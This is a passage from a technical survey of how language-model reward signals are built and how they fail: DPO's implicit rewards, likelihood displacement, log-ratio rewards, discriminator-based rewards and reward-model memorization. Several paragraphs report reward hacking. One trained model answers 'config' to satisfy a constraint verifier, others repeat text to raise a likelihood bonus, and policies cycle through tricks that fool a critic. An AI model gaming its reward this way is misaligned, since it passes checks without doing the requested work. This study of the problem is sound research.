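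Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. A proposed cycle is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. Each prompt described a network, and the two responses listed its points in different orders, only one of which formed a Hamiltonian cycle. With a one-billion-parameter model, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly and the explicit reward 98.0%. But the implicit reward's language model generated no correct cycles, even for networks in the training set.

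Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward, because it depends on a ratio of probabilities, can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the probability of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, δ is 1 and β is 0.1, that probability grows by a factor of at most about 22,000. The trained model still needs at least 45 million attempts, on average, to write a correct answer.

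Two other explanations also failed. An implicit reward uses the representation at every token, while an explicit one normally uses only the last token's. However, explicit models trained on the representations of all tokens did not show the same weakness. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward did not close the gap either.

### Rewards for single tokens

A log-ratio splits into one term per token, which may help locate a mistake. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and inserted two errors, a salary of $250,000 instead of $38,000 and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The log-ratios of a model trained with DPO changed at the wrong words and hardly changed elsewhere. The example is promising, but it is only an illustration and gives no error rate.

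Some methods use the running total of these terms to score unfinished solutions. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that this use doesn't match the training when the labels record only whether the final answer is correct. Suppose a correct two-step solution should receive a total of 2. Step rewards of 1 and 1 fit the label, but so do 5 and −3, so the score after the first step could be 1 or 5.

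A single token can also dominate a response's implicit reward, so the reward may depend on one unusual word. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) measured how much DPO changed the log-probability that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model assigned to each token. Most changes lay between −2.5 and 2.5 nats, but the lowest change in a response was typically around −10. One such token cancels the gain from 50 tokens that each rose by 0.2 nats.

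### Why preferred responses become less likely

During DPO training, the probability of the preferred responses often falls, though less than that of the rejected ones. Rafailov and colleagues show that some decline is to be expected. For any trained model π,

average of β log(π/π_ref) over the reference model's responses = −β × KL(π_ref from π).

The right side is zero at the start of training and negative as soon as the two models differ. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO. If this step succeeds, the preferred responses are distributed like the reference model's own, so their average implicit reward must fall.

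In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the optimal model's implicit rewards were 0.15, 1.15 and −0.85. Their average, weighted by the reference model's probabilities of 60%, 5% and 35%, is −0.15, although two of the three answers became more likely. The average implicit reward can therefore fall even when training works perfectly.

Rafailov and colleagues checked the argument with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that summarized Reddit posts. When the model was first fine-tuned on the preferred summaries, DPO lowered the implicit reward of both preferred and rejected summaries. Without this fine-tuning, the implicit reward of the preferred summaries stayed above zero and showed no clear trend. But the argument concerns only an average, so we can't use it to identify which responses gain the lost probability, and some of them may be bad.

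### When the opposite answer gains

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in preferred responses likelihood displacement. They consider it benign if the probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. To see where it goes, they trained models with DPO on a single prompt whose two responses were one token each. The table shows the largest average drop during training:

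| Model | Training pair | Preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of No, but also Yes and Yeah |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another spelling of No, but also Yes |

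OLMo's implicit reward for No fell by 4.4β nats, while the reward for Yes rose. The model now ranks No above Never, as it was trained to, but it gives Yes a higher reward than either. Displacement also occurred in models without prior fine-tuning, so the KL argument can't fully explain it.

The cause is again that the preferred and rejected responses are similar. A language model computes each token's logit as the dot product of its internal representation with a vector for that token. Training on a pair moves the representation in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose these vectors have only one coordinate, which is +1 for Yes, −1 for No and −1.5 for Never. Preferring No to Never moves the representation by −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5. This raises the logit of Yes by 0.5 and lowers the logits of No by 0.5 and Never by 0.75. Training also adjusts the token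 vectors, which can offset part of this effect.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). They add up the representations at all tokens of each response, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. They then trained models on UltraFeedback, using groups of 512 pairs with low, medium or high scores. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, and in groups with low scores it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the drop in probability.

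Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe prompts, but the models refused less often afterward. For each prompt, they had the model write two responses and labeled refusals as preferred. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so the training mostly raised the probability of one refusal relative to another. On the training prompts, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts.

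Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented this and raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but including more lowered refusals again. Razin and colleagues note that displacement may often be harmless in general chat, where DPO has a good record.

### Changes to the training loss

A common remedy is to add a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response. In the refusal experiment it prevented the drop but helped less than filtering. It can also damage the reward. Im and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and measured how often the implicit reward ranked pairs from three data sets correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the percentages were:

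| Training | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.7 | 59.6 | 68.2 |
| DPO with SFT term | 37.7 | 46.9 | 32.0 |
| N-DPO | 77.2 | 58.7 | 75.0 |

With the SFT term, the Llama model's reward was less accurate than guessing on all three sets. Accuracy fell less for the Mistral and OLMo models, but the Llama result shows that training a model to make good responses likely doesn't ensure that its reward ranks responses well.

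N-DPO is the remedy that Im and colleagues propose. It adds a penalty when the combined probability of the two responses moves away from its value under the reference model:

λ × (log [(π(preferred) + π(rejected)) / (π_ref(preferred) + π_ref(rejected))])².

If the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 30%, the rejected one 40% and an unseen one 30%, the trained model can move the first two to 50% and 20% without a penalty. Their sum is still 70%, so the unseen response stays at 30%. For real text, Im and colleagues replace each probability with its geometric average per token, since whole-response probabilities are tiny and depend strongly on length. The sum of these averages doesn't measure how much probability remains for other responses, so keeping it fixed no longer guarantees that an unseen response keeps its probability.

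N-DPO still reduced displacement, mainly by limiting extreme drops on single tokens. Llama's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 21.7% with DPO to 25.0% with N-DPO, and its average on seven general benchmarks went from 3.3 points below the reference model to 3.0 above. A version for SimPO, a method that uses no reference model, had mixed results.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, keep the loss and rebalance its two halves. Let s₁ and s₂ be the gradients of the preferred and the rejected response, the directions in which the model's parameters must move to make each more likely. If the loss gives them weights d₁ and d₂, a small training step changes the two log-probabilities in proportion to

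preferred: d₁|s₁|² − d₂(s₁ · s₂)

rejected: d₁(s₁ · s₂) − d₂|s₂|².

DPO always gives the weights d₁ and d₂ the same value. Suppose s₁ has length 1, s₂ has length 2, and their dot product is 1.2. With both weights at 1, the preferred response changes by −0.2 and the rejected one by −2.8. The margin grows, but both responses become less likely. The preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely if d₁/d₂ is between 1.2 and 3.3. Chen and colleagues adjust the weights to aim for a d₁/d₂ of |s₂|/|s₁|, which is 2 here, the middle of this range on a logarithmic scale.

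On Mistral 7B, this adjustment raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. But the original run had evidently failed, since it scored 22.7% on multiple-choice science questions and several other methods averaged about 36 without the adjustment. Those methods gained almost nothing from it, and DPO on Qwen 2.5 7B improved by only half a point. The adjustment seems to help failed runs more than successful ones.

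*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty for diverging from the reference model. The KL penalty uses the function t log t, where t is π/π_ref, and this function has its minimum at a t of about 0.37. The paper proves that a penalty can resist displacement only if its function has its minimum at 1 or above. The paper's own loss, SquaredPO, meets this condition. It reduced displacement and did about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks. However, the condition may not be sufficient, and the main evaluation used one model and one data set.

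### Dividing a strong model by a weak one

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, obtained a useful log-ratio reward without training a reward model at all. They took two existing language models from the same family and scored each response with

log(π_strong/π_weak).

One study tested 221 pairs of models, based on Llama 8B or Mistral 7B, on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with human-checked labels. Accuracy was about 50% when the two models in a pair had nearly equal scores on ArenaHard, a test of how well models answer difficult user requests, and it rose as the gap between their scores widened.

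The main Mistral pair scores a response by the log of its probability under a DPO-trained model divided by its probability under that model's fine-tuned predecessor. Its accuracy was 77.2%, which rose to 82.6% when instructions and examples suited to each prompt's domain were added. The best explicit reward model built on Mistral 7B reached 80.4%, and a leading one built on Llama 3 8B reached 90.4%. These reward models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't contradict the matched experiments, but it shows that a log-ratio can be competitive.

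Dividing by a weak model's likelihood may help because it removes familiarity that the two models share. Suppose the strong model gives a careful answer a log-probability of −180 nats and a short cliché −120, while the weak model gives them −190 and −118. Under the strong model alone, the cliché scores 60 nats higher, mostly because it is short and common. The log-ratio is +10 for the careful answer and −2 for the cliché. Contrastive decoding, an earlier method for generating text, also selects text to which a strong model assigns a much higher probability than a weak one does.

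The strong Mistral model scored only 50.0% when asked to judge the pairs in words. That comparison doesn't test the explanation, because a written verdict is different from a likelihood.

As with any ratio of two sources, differences other than quality also affect the score. Xu and colleagues recommend choosing both models from the same family to limit such differences. Results for three versions of Mistral show that they can still matter:

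| Log-ratio | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO model over fine-tuned model | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.4 | 73.8 |
| Fine-tuned model over base model | 79.6 | 65.6 | 52.8 | 70.0 |
| DPO model over base model | 89.9 | 65.6 | 62.8 | 71.9 |

For each response, the log-ratio in the last row is the sum of the log-ratios in the first two rows. The log-ratio for the step from base to fine-tuned model contains almost no information about safety, and including it lowers accuracy on safety from 82.4% to 62.8%. This is an exception to the rule that a wider gap between the models is better.

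In another experiment, DPO training ran in several rounds, each with the previous round's model as its reference. The derivation of DPO implies dividing the trained model's probability by that reference's, but dividing by the original base model's probability gave more accurate rewards. Successive models may differ too little for their ratio to be distinguishable from noise.

Xu and colleagues also used the labels to train Llama 3 8B. Labels from the log-ratio of the DPO model to the fine-tuned model raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 22.9% to 39.9%. Labels from the log-ratio of the fine-tuned model to the base model raised it only to 23.3%, while labels from the leading explicit reward model raised it to 55.2%. On ArenaHard, however, the first set of labels produced a win rate of 34.6%, compared with 30.6% for the explicit reward model's labels.

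## Training language models to produce likely or expert-like text

A reward that ranks finished responses fairly well can still fail when a language model trains on it, because training favors whatever text scores highest, including text that nobody had written before. Researchers detect this by training a model on the reward and measuring the quality of its responses separately.

### A bonus for likely responses

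Users often attach constraints to a request, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. A program called a verifier can check such a constraint, so developers use verifiers to compute rewards in training. But a verifier doesn't check anything else about the response. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model was asked to say what a piece of Python code does without using any word more than five times. The model, trained on the verifier's reward alone, answered "config", which satisfies the constraint.

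A similar pattern appeared in three pairs of published OLMo 3 models. In each pair, the model trained with verifier rewards satisfied more constraints than its predecessor but answered the requests less well. Given the request without the constraint, the predecessor also assigned these responses a lower likelihood than its own. This result suggested adding that likelihood to the reward.

The bonus was 0.1 × exp(ℓ), where ℓ is the response's average log-probability per token under the frozen reference model, given only the request. A response earned the bonus only if it satisfied at least one constraint. With Qwen3 1.7B, the average log-probability rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but judged quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91 on a scale of 1 to 10. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of distinct pairs of neighboring tokens fell from 0.713 to 0.177. The model had learned to repeat itself,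 which makes each next token easy to predict.

The bonus was small, rising from about 0.02 to 0.05, compared with a verifier reward of up to 1. But the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If they all satisfy the constraints equally well, the bonus alone determines which ones are reinforced.

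### Why Bayes' rule seemed to support the bonus

Let x be the request, c the constraint and y the response. Bayes' rule gives

log p(y|x,c) = log p(c|x,y) + log p(y|x) − log p(c|x).

The last term is the same for every response. The first term on the right is high when the response satisfies the constraint, which the verifier checks. The middle term is the log-likelihood of the response given the request alone. Training on a verifier leaves this term out, so adding it seems to complete the formula.

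But the formula uses the total log-likelihood, and the bonus uses the average per token. Suppose a 100-token answer averages −1.5 nats per token, and the model adds 900 tokens of repetition that average −0.1. The total falls from −150 to −240 nats, so the longer response is much less likely. Yet the average rises from −1.5 to −0.24, and the bonus more than triples. The experiment shows the same pattern. Multiplying average length by average log-likelihood gives a total of roughly −730 nats before training and −1,140 after it.

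Using the total log-likelihood would create the opposite problem by favoring short answers. A one-word answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a log-likelihood of −6.9 nats, far higher than that of most full explanations. Even the exact formula only ranks responses by their probability under a model. As with the weighted coin, the most probable response may be neither typical nor good.

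### Paying only inside a likelihood band

Yoon and colleagues replaced the bonus with a method called CALIF (calibrated likelihood for instruction following), which works as follows:

1. Before training, the reference model writes one response to the request with the constraint and one to the request alone.
2. The reference model scores both responses given the request alone. The first score is the lower bound of a band, and the second is the upper bound.
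3. During training, a response that scores below the band earns only the verifier's reward.
4. A response inside the band earns an extra 0.1 if it satisfies at least one constraint.
5. A response above the band earns nothing, even if it satisfies every constraint.

If the band runs from −1.8 to −1.1, responses that satisfy the constraint receive a reward of 1 at −5, 1.1 at −1.4 and 0 at −0.5. The upper bound is based on the assumption that the reference model already answers plain requests well, so a much higher likelihood is more likely to indicate repetition than a better answer. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, the method gives the verifier's reward up to the upper bound and zero above it.

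The table gives the results for Qwen3 1.7B on IFBench, a benchmark of constrained requests:

| Training reward | Constraints satisfied (%) | Quality | Log-likelihood per token | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Verifier and direct bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.0 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
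| CALIF without upper bound | 30.7 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

Quality was low at both extremes of likelihood. Removing the lower bound led to very short, unlikely responses, and removing the upper bound led to longer and more predictable ones.

Across five model configurations with up to eight billion parameters, verifier-only training raised constraint satisfaction from 27.0% to 44.9% but lowered quality from 4.51 to 2.96. CALIF raised quality slightly, to 4.59, and constraint satisfaction to 34.6%, which is less than half the gain from verifier-only training. However, part of the verifier-only gain came from answers like "config". On prompts where a model failed the verifier before training and passed afterward, quality fell by 2.05 points with verifier-only training and by 0.28 with CALIF.

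A stronger KL penalty did not achieve the same result. When Yoon and colleagues made it strong enough to restore Qwen3 1.7B's original quality, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%. On three other instruction-following benchmarks, CALIF also improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, whereas verifier-only training did so in 14.

All the quality scores come from a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with no human ratings to check them. If such judges give predictable text higher scores, they could exaggerate CALIF's advantage over verifier-only training. But that bias can't explain the low scores for the direct bonus, which produced the most predictable responses. The judge's instructions also included depth as a criterion, which may lower the scores of short answers. Using a judge's score directly as the reward usually led to higher quality scores than CALIF, but those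 judges used the same instructions as the final evaluation.

### The likelihood of a known answer

When a model is rewarded for the likelihood of text it writes itself, it can raise its reward by repeating itself. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 avoid this by scoring a fixed text, a reference answer from the data. The model writes out its reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then gives to that answer. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) treats the reasoning as a hidden variable meant to make the correct answer more likely.

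The probability a model gives to a reference answer is more closely tied to correctness than the likelihood of its own response. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) starts from a verifier that gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. If only one string counts as a match, the model's expected reward after a given piece of reasoning is the probability it gives to that string. Using this probability as the reward gives the same expected reward without a verifier. *DARL* (2026) describes a related method, RLPR, as rewarding the model's confidence in the reference answer.

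The probability of the reference answer is a poor reward signal when the answer is long or difficult. Suppose a reference answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1 after one chain of reasoning and 0.2 after a better one. The two rewards are about 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁴, both practically zero, but their logarithms differ substantially, at about −46 and −32 nats. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the probability reward produces no learning when the reference answer initially has almost zero probability. It compares this reward with log-probability and log-probability per token.

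The gradient of the log-probability reward also includes a term that directly raises the likelihood of the reference answer, much as SFT does. The reward can therefore rise even if the reasoning doesn't improve.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, tested two such rewards on Qwen 2.5 models and reported the better one for each task. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24. DeepMath contains harder math problems, and the poetry task asks for a poem that fits a description. The table also includes RARO, their own method, which trains a critic to tell expert answers from the model's. The figures are percentages of correct answers or, for poetry, of wins against the original human poem:

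| Task and model size | Before training | SFT | Reference-answer likelihood | RARO | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 2.2 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 25.0 | – |

The likelihood reward helped on DeepMath, where it did better than SFT at every size, but it hardly helped on Countdown. Cai and colleagues suspect that the untrained model's reasoning was too poor for its probabilities to be informative. Another possible reason is that Countdown problems can have several solutions. With the numbers 19, 11, 48 and 6, both 48/(19 − (11 + 6)) and 48/(19 − 11 − 6) equal 24, but only one can be the reference answer.

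Poems are an even worse fit, because many different poems can suit the same description. One of the two rewards also had a floor, which gave the same score to all reference answers with a log-probability below −10 nats. A 100-token poem with a probability of 0.5 per token has a log-probability of about −69 nats, so this reward could hardly distinguish good reasoning from bad. The other reward had no floor, and poetry still improved very little.

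### A critic that compares two answers

RARO uses one language model in two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and gives an answer. As the critic, it receives this answer and the expert's in unknown order, reasons about them, and either picks the expert's answer or declares a tie. On the math tasks the rewards are:

| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
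| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |

On math problems, RARO's reward comes close to checking the answer. The expert's answer on DeepMath is the known correct one, and on Countdown it is a GPT-5 solution, kept only if it solved the puzzle. If the policy gives the same answer as the expert, the critic can only guess, which earns 0.5 on average, so it does better by declaring a tie. If the answers differ on DeepMath, the policy's is usually wrong, and the critic can earn 1 by identifying the expert's. RARO's results on these tasks therefore show that a model can learn from correct answers without a verifier, but they don't show that resembling an expert is enough.

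Poetry is a better test of resemblance, since a poem can differ from the expert's without being wrong. RARO won 25% of comparisons with the human poems, and SFT won 6%. The judge was again a language model, GPT-5. RARO's critic also started as a trained language model, so the results may partly reflect what it had already learned about good poems.

Cai and colleagues also tried DPO on the same data, with the expert's answer as the preferred response and the model's own as the rejected one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's poetry score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 35.0 before any training and 48.6, 10.3 and 29.3 after the first, second and third rounds. On Countdown, accuracy fell from 40.4% after the first round to 32.2% after the third.

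RARO can also collapse. Half of the critic's training pairs come from a replay buffer, a store of the policy's earlier answers. Without the buffer, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps. Cai and colleagues think the policy cycled through tricks that the critic had forgotten. The critic eventually output only ties, which left the policy with nothing to learn from. Accuracy on DeepMath was 35.4% without the buffer and 41.3% with it. The same collapse occurred when the critic judged answers without reasoning first. In the poetry task, rewards swung even with the buffer.

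### Choosing positive examples by their answers

Other methods build correctness into the discriminator's training data. Their results are therefore not evidence that resemblance alone produces good reasoning.

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) adapt AIRL to written reasoning. They argue that a discriminator trained to separate all of the expert's reasoning from all of the model's would learn to recognize style. In their method, R-AIRL, the positive examples are the expert's reasoning and any reasoning by the model that reaches the expert's answer. The negative examples are reasoning by the model that reaches a different answer and copies of the expert's reasoning with deliberate errors, so both sets contain text from both sources.

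With Qwen 2.5 3B on GSM8K, the simple split between expert and model gave 31% accuracy, compared with 56% when the labels depended on the answer. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and then to 0.54 with the corrupted copies. This is the most direct evidence here against rewarding resemblance alone, though it comes from one small model on one data set.

Fanconi and colleagues then compared R-AIRL with SFT on three larger models and three data sets. With a reward based only on the last token, R-AIRL was more accurate in seven of nine cases. On GSM8K it led by 14 to 16 points, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 85.8% with R-AIRL and 70.1% with SFT. On medical and general science questions, the differences were at most four points in either direction. Training with a verifier did better in all nine cases and brought Qwen 2.5 7B to 89.0% on GSM8K.

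Rewarding every token was much less stable, and Qwen 2.5 7B reached only 38.4% on GSM8K with this method. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not, which Fanconi and colleagues attribute to the discriminator's mistakes on individual tokens. They chose each model's final checkpoint by its accuracy on validation questions, so this choice also relied on known answers.

Rewards for single tokens were more useful for locating mistakes. When a number or operator in a correct solution was changed, the Llama model's reward dropped most sharply within one token of the error in 66% of cases, compared with 12% by chance. However, the discriminator had been trained on the same kinds of errors.

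Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AIRL-S*, use no expert at all in their main experiments. Their discriminator contrasts the model's own solutions that reached the correct answer with its current solutions, whether correct or not. Let s(x) be the chance that a partial solution x leads to the correct answer, S the model's overall chance on that question, and m(x) how often the model writes x. If both sets come from the same version of the model, then p(x) = m(x) · s(x)/S and q(x) = m(x), so the exact density ratio is

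p(x)/q(x) = s(x)/S.

If the model solves a question 40% of the time, but 60% of the time after a certain first step, the log-ratio for that step is log 1.5, or 0.41 nats. The ratio therefore measures progress toward a correct answer. In practice, the stored solutions come partly from earlier versions of the model, so some difference in source remains.

Training on this reward and a reward for correct final answers in equal parts raised Qwen 2.5 7B's average over eight math, science and coding benchmarks from 48.9% to 57.5%. Jin and colleagues also tested each reward alone:

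| Reward | MATH500 | AMC | MBPP (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final answer only | 76.6 | 54.2 | 81.6 |
| Discriminator only | 79.4 | 57.8 | 80.7 |
| Both equally | 80.2 | 59.0 | 83.3 |

Some of these gaps are only a few questions wide. AMC has 83 questions, so the gain from 54.2% to 59.0% amounts to four.

The discriminator of Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, judges slices of reasoning about 320 tokens long. It starts by learning from another model's verdicts on whether slices are sound. During joint training, it earns one reward for telling slices of DeepSeek-R1's solutions from the trained model's slices, and another when its verdicts agree with the correctness of the final answer. The trained model is paid for a correct answer and for the share of its slices judged sound. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a difficult high-school competition,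 a seven-billion-parameter model reached these accuracies:

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 54.0 |
| Reward for correct answers | 56.3 |
| The same, plus a fixed discriminator | 58.6 |
| Discriminator also trained on answer correctness | 59.4 |
| Discriminator also trained on the source of slices | 60.2 |
| Discriminator also trained on both | 61.3 |

Training on the source of the slices added 1.6 points to the fixed discriminator's result, so resemblance to a stronger model's reasoning may help a little beyond other information about quality. But the gain is about half a problem, even though the figures are averages over 30 runs.

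Liu and colleagues also dropped the reward for correct answers and stopped each solution after three slices. Accuracy was 57.7% after six hours of training, compared with 56.3% after 16 hours of ordinary training on correct answers. The discriminator had first learned from verdicts on soundness, so its reward didn't measure pure resemblance either.

### Imitating a teacher's responses

Distillation trains a student model on the output of a stronger teacher. When the teacher is a commercial model, developers often have only its text, not its probabilities. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) present generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which trains a discriminator to tell the teacher's responses from the student's and uses the discriminator's output as the student's reward. Unlike R-AIRL or AIRL-S, GAD labels examples purely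 by source, so the reward measures resemblance to the teacher.

GAD consistently outperformed fine-tuning the student on the teacher's responses. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 student became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, in an automatic evaluation on everyday chat prompts. Resemblance can therefore be a useful target when the teacher is much better than the student. But GPT-4o, an older model from the teacher's developer, assigned the scores and may favor the teacher's style over equally good alternatives.

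Zhu and Wang point out that, before the adversarial phase, GAD fine-tunes the student on the teacher's responses and trains the discriminator separately. The fine-tuning makes the student's responses more like the teacher's, so the discriminator's task is harder and its scores are more informative. Zhu and Wang did not train the discriminator separately beforehand in their own robot experiments, where a discriminator soon reached almost perfect accuracy.

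*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines which student responses the discriminator should train on. It shows that the reward depends explicitly on this choice, as the density ratio implies. It proposes keeping some comparisons in the discriminator's training data while the student continues to learn from fresh responses. This addresses the same kind of instability that RARO's replay buffer addresses.

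A discriminator can also transfer a style on its own. In a demonstration by Liu and colleagues, a discriminator learned to distinguish reasoning by Google's Gemini from reasoning by DeepSeek, then helped train a third model on math problems. The third model never trained directly on Gemini's text. Human experts could distinguish its reasoning from Gemini's 82.3% of the time before the training and 55.9% after it, where guessing would give 50%. The experts judged only the source of the reasoning, so the result shows that the model imitated Gemini successfully but doesn't show that its mathematics improved.

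## What finished reward models have memorized

Explicit reward models train on contrasts between preferred and rejected responses. If a rater sorted both from one pool, the exact density ratio doesn't depend on how common a response is. Yet finished reward models give higher scores to some kinds of familiar text. They may have memorized particular preference pairs, or they may have kept a bias toward familiar words from pretraining, the earlier training on general text that produced the base model. Researchers can test for this bias by changing the base model and keeping the preference data the same. A reward model may also score a response by its source, such as the language model that wrote it, instead of by its content.

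### One reward model, trained 25 times

Verhoeven and colleagues measured how much pairs were memorized in two sets of human preferences. In PRISM, about 1,400 people rated responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100, which yields 57,900 pairs. In the part of Community Alignment that they used, about 770 people in India and the United States repeatedly picked the best of four responses, all written by Llama 3.3 70B. This yields 137,000 pairs.

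For each data set, they trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 25 overlapping subsets and calculated a memorization score for each pair, which measures how much training on the pair raised the probability of ranking it correctly. Most pairs had a high probability of being ranked correctly whether or not the model had trained on them, and high memorization scores were rare. In a smaller check on PRISM with a three-billion-parameter model, the scores were slightly higher and correlated strongly with those from the one-billion-parameter model.

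The memorization score can be positive even if the ranking stays the same. Suppose the preferred response leads by 0.4 reward points when the pair is left out of training and by 2 points when it is included. The Bradley–Terry probability then rises from 0.60 to 0.88, so the score is 0.28, although the model ranks the pair correctly both times.

Verhoeven and colleagues always left out all of a user's pairs together, so the score also includes anything a model learned from the same person's other choices. They consider this a minor problem because scores vary much more within users than between them.

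Verhoeven and colleagues also trained the models for three passes over the data, although accuracy on new pairs was highest after one. By the end, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. Many developers stop after one pass, so their reward models may memorize less. But Verhoeven and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, which usually reduces memorization.

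### Pairs with a clear preference

To find out which pairs the models memorized, Verhoeven and colleagues described each pair by features such as the difference in length, the tone, and whether a response complied with the request. A small neural network then used these features to predict three quantities: the probability of ranking the pair correctly after training on it, the probability without training on it, and the difference between the two. The network explained 56%, 52% and 39% of the variance in these quantities, respectively, on PRISM, and 63%, 38% and 33% on Community Alignment.

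The table shows how far each group of features moved the network's predictions on average. Only the relative sizes matter:

| Data set | Features | Pair in training | Pair left out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Model that wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| PRISM | Strength of the user's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| PRISM | Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
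| Community Alignment | Strength of preference | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Community Alignment | Traits of the user | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Community Alignment | Length and complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

In both data sets, the stronger the preference, the more a pair gained from being in the training set. On PRISM, the probability of ranking a training pair correctly rose steadily with the gap between the user's two ratings, but for held-out pairs it hardly changed except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a poor use of memory, because a good reward model would handle obvious cases by general rules and memorize only difficult ones. They suggest it happens because widening the reward gap on clear pairs is a safe way to lower the training loss.

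Part of the pattern may have other causes. The loss for PRISM included the difference between the user's ratings, so the models received this information directly during training. The loss for Community Alignment did not, and Verhoeven and colleagues estimated the strength of preference from prompts that several users had answered. But if one user chose response A over B and another chose B over A, no reward model that receives only the text can rank both pairs correctly. Its probabilities on such training pairs must be lower than on pairs where users agree, whether or not it memorizes them.

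### Who wrote the response and who rated it

On PRISM, the identity of the model that wrote a response contributed the most, on average, to all three predictions. The reward models ranked the 21 language models much as the users did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.85. When a user preferred a response from an unpopular model to one from a popular model, the reward models often got the pair wrong if it was held out, but did much better if they had trained on it. They had apparently learned which language models usually win and then memorized the exceptions.

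This resembles the source term in the density ratio when good and bad examples come from different pools, although here people did rate the responses. Knowing which model wrote a response can improve a guess about its quality if some models generally write better answers. But it doesn't help identify a good answer from a weak model, and it may mislead when a new model imitates the style of a popular one.

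The author's apparent importance also depends on the measure. Author identity alone explained only 2% of the variance in memorization scores, while the strength of preference explained 21%. The large average contribution of author identity therefore depends on how it combines with other features.

A single model wrote all the responses in Community Alignment, so differences between authors can't explain the results there. The reward models had trouble with held-out pairs from people whose education ended at secondary school or earlier. They made up 14% of the users, and nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English proficiency or choice of topics and concluded that the models had memorized something specific to the second round. But education and recruitment round overlap almost completely, so the regression can't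 separate their effects.

### Length, lists and other simple cues

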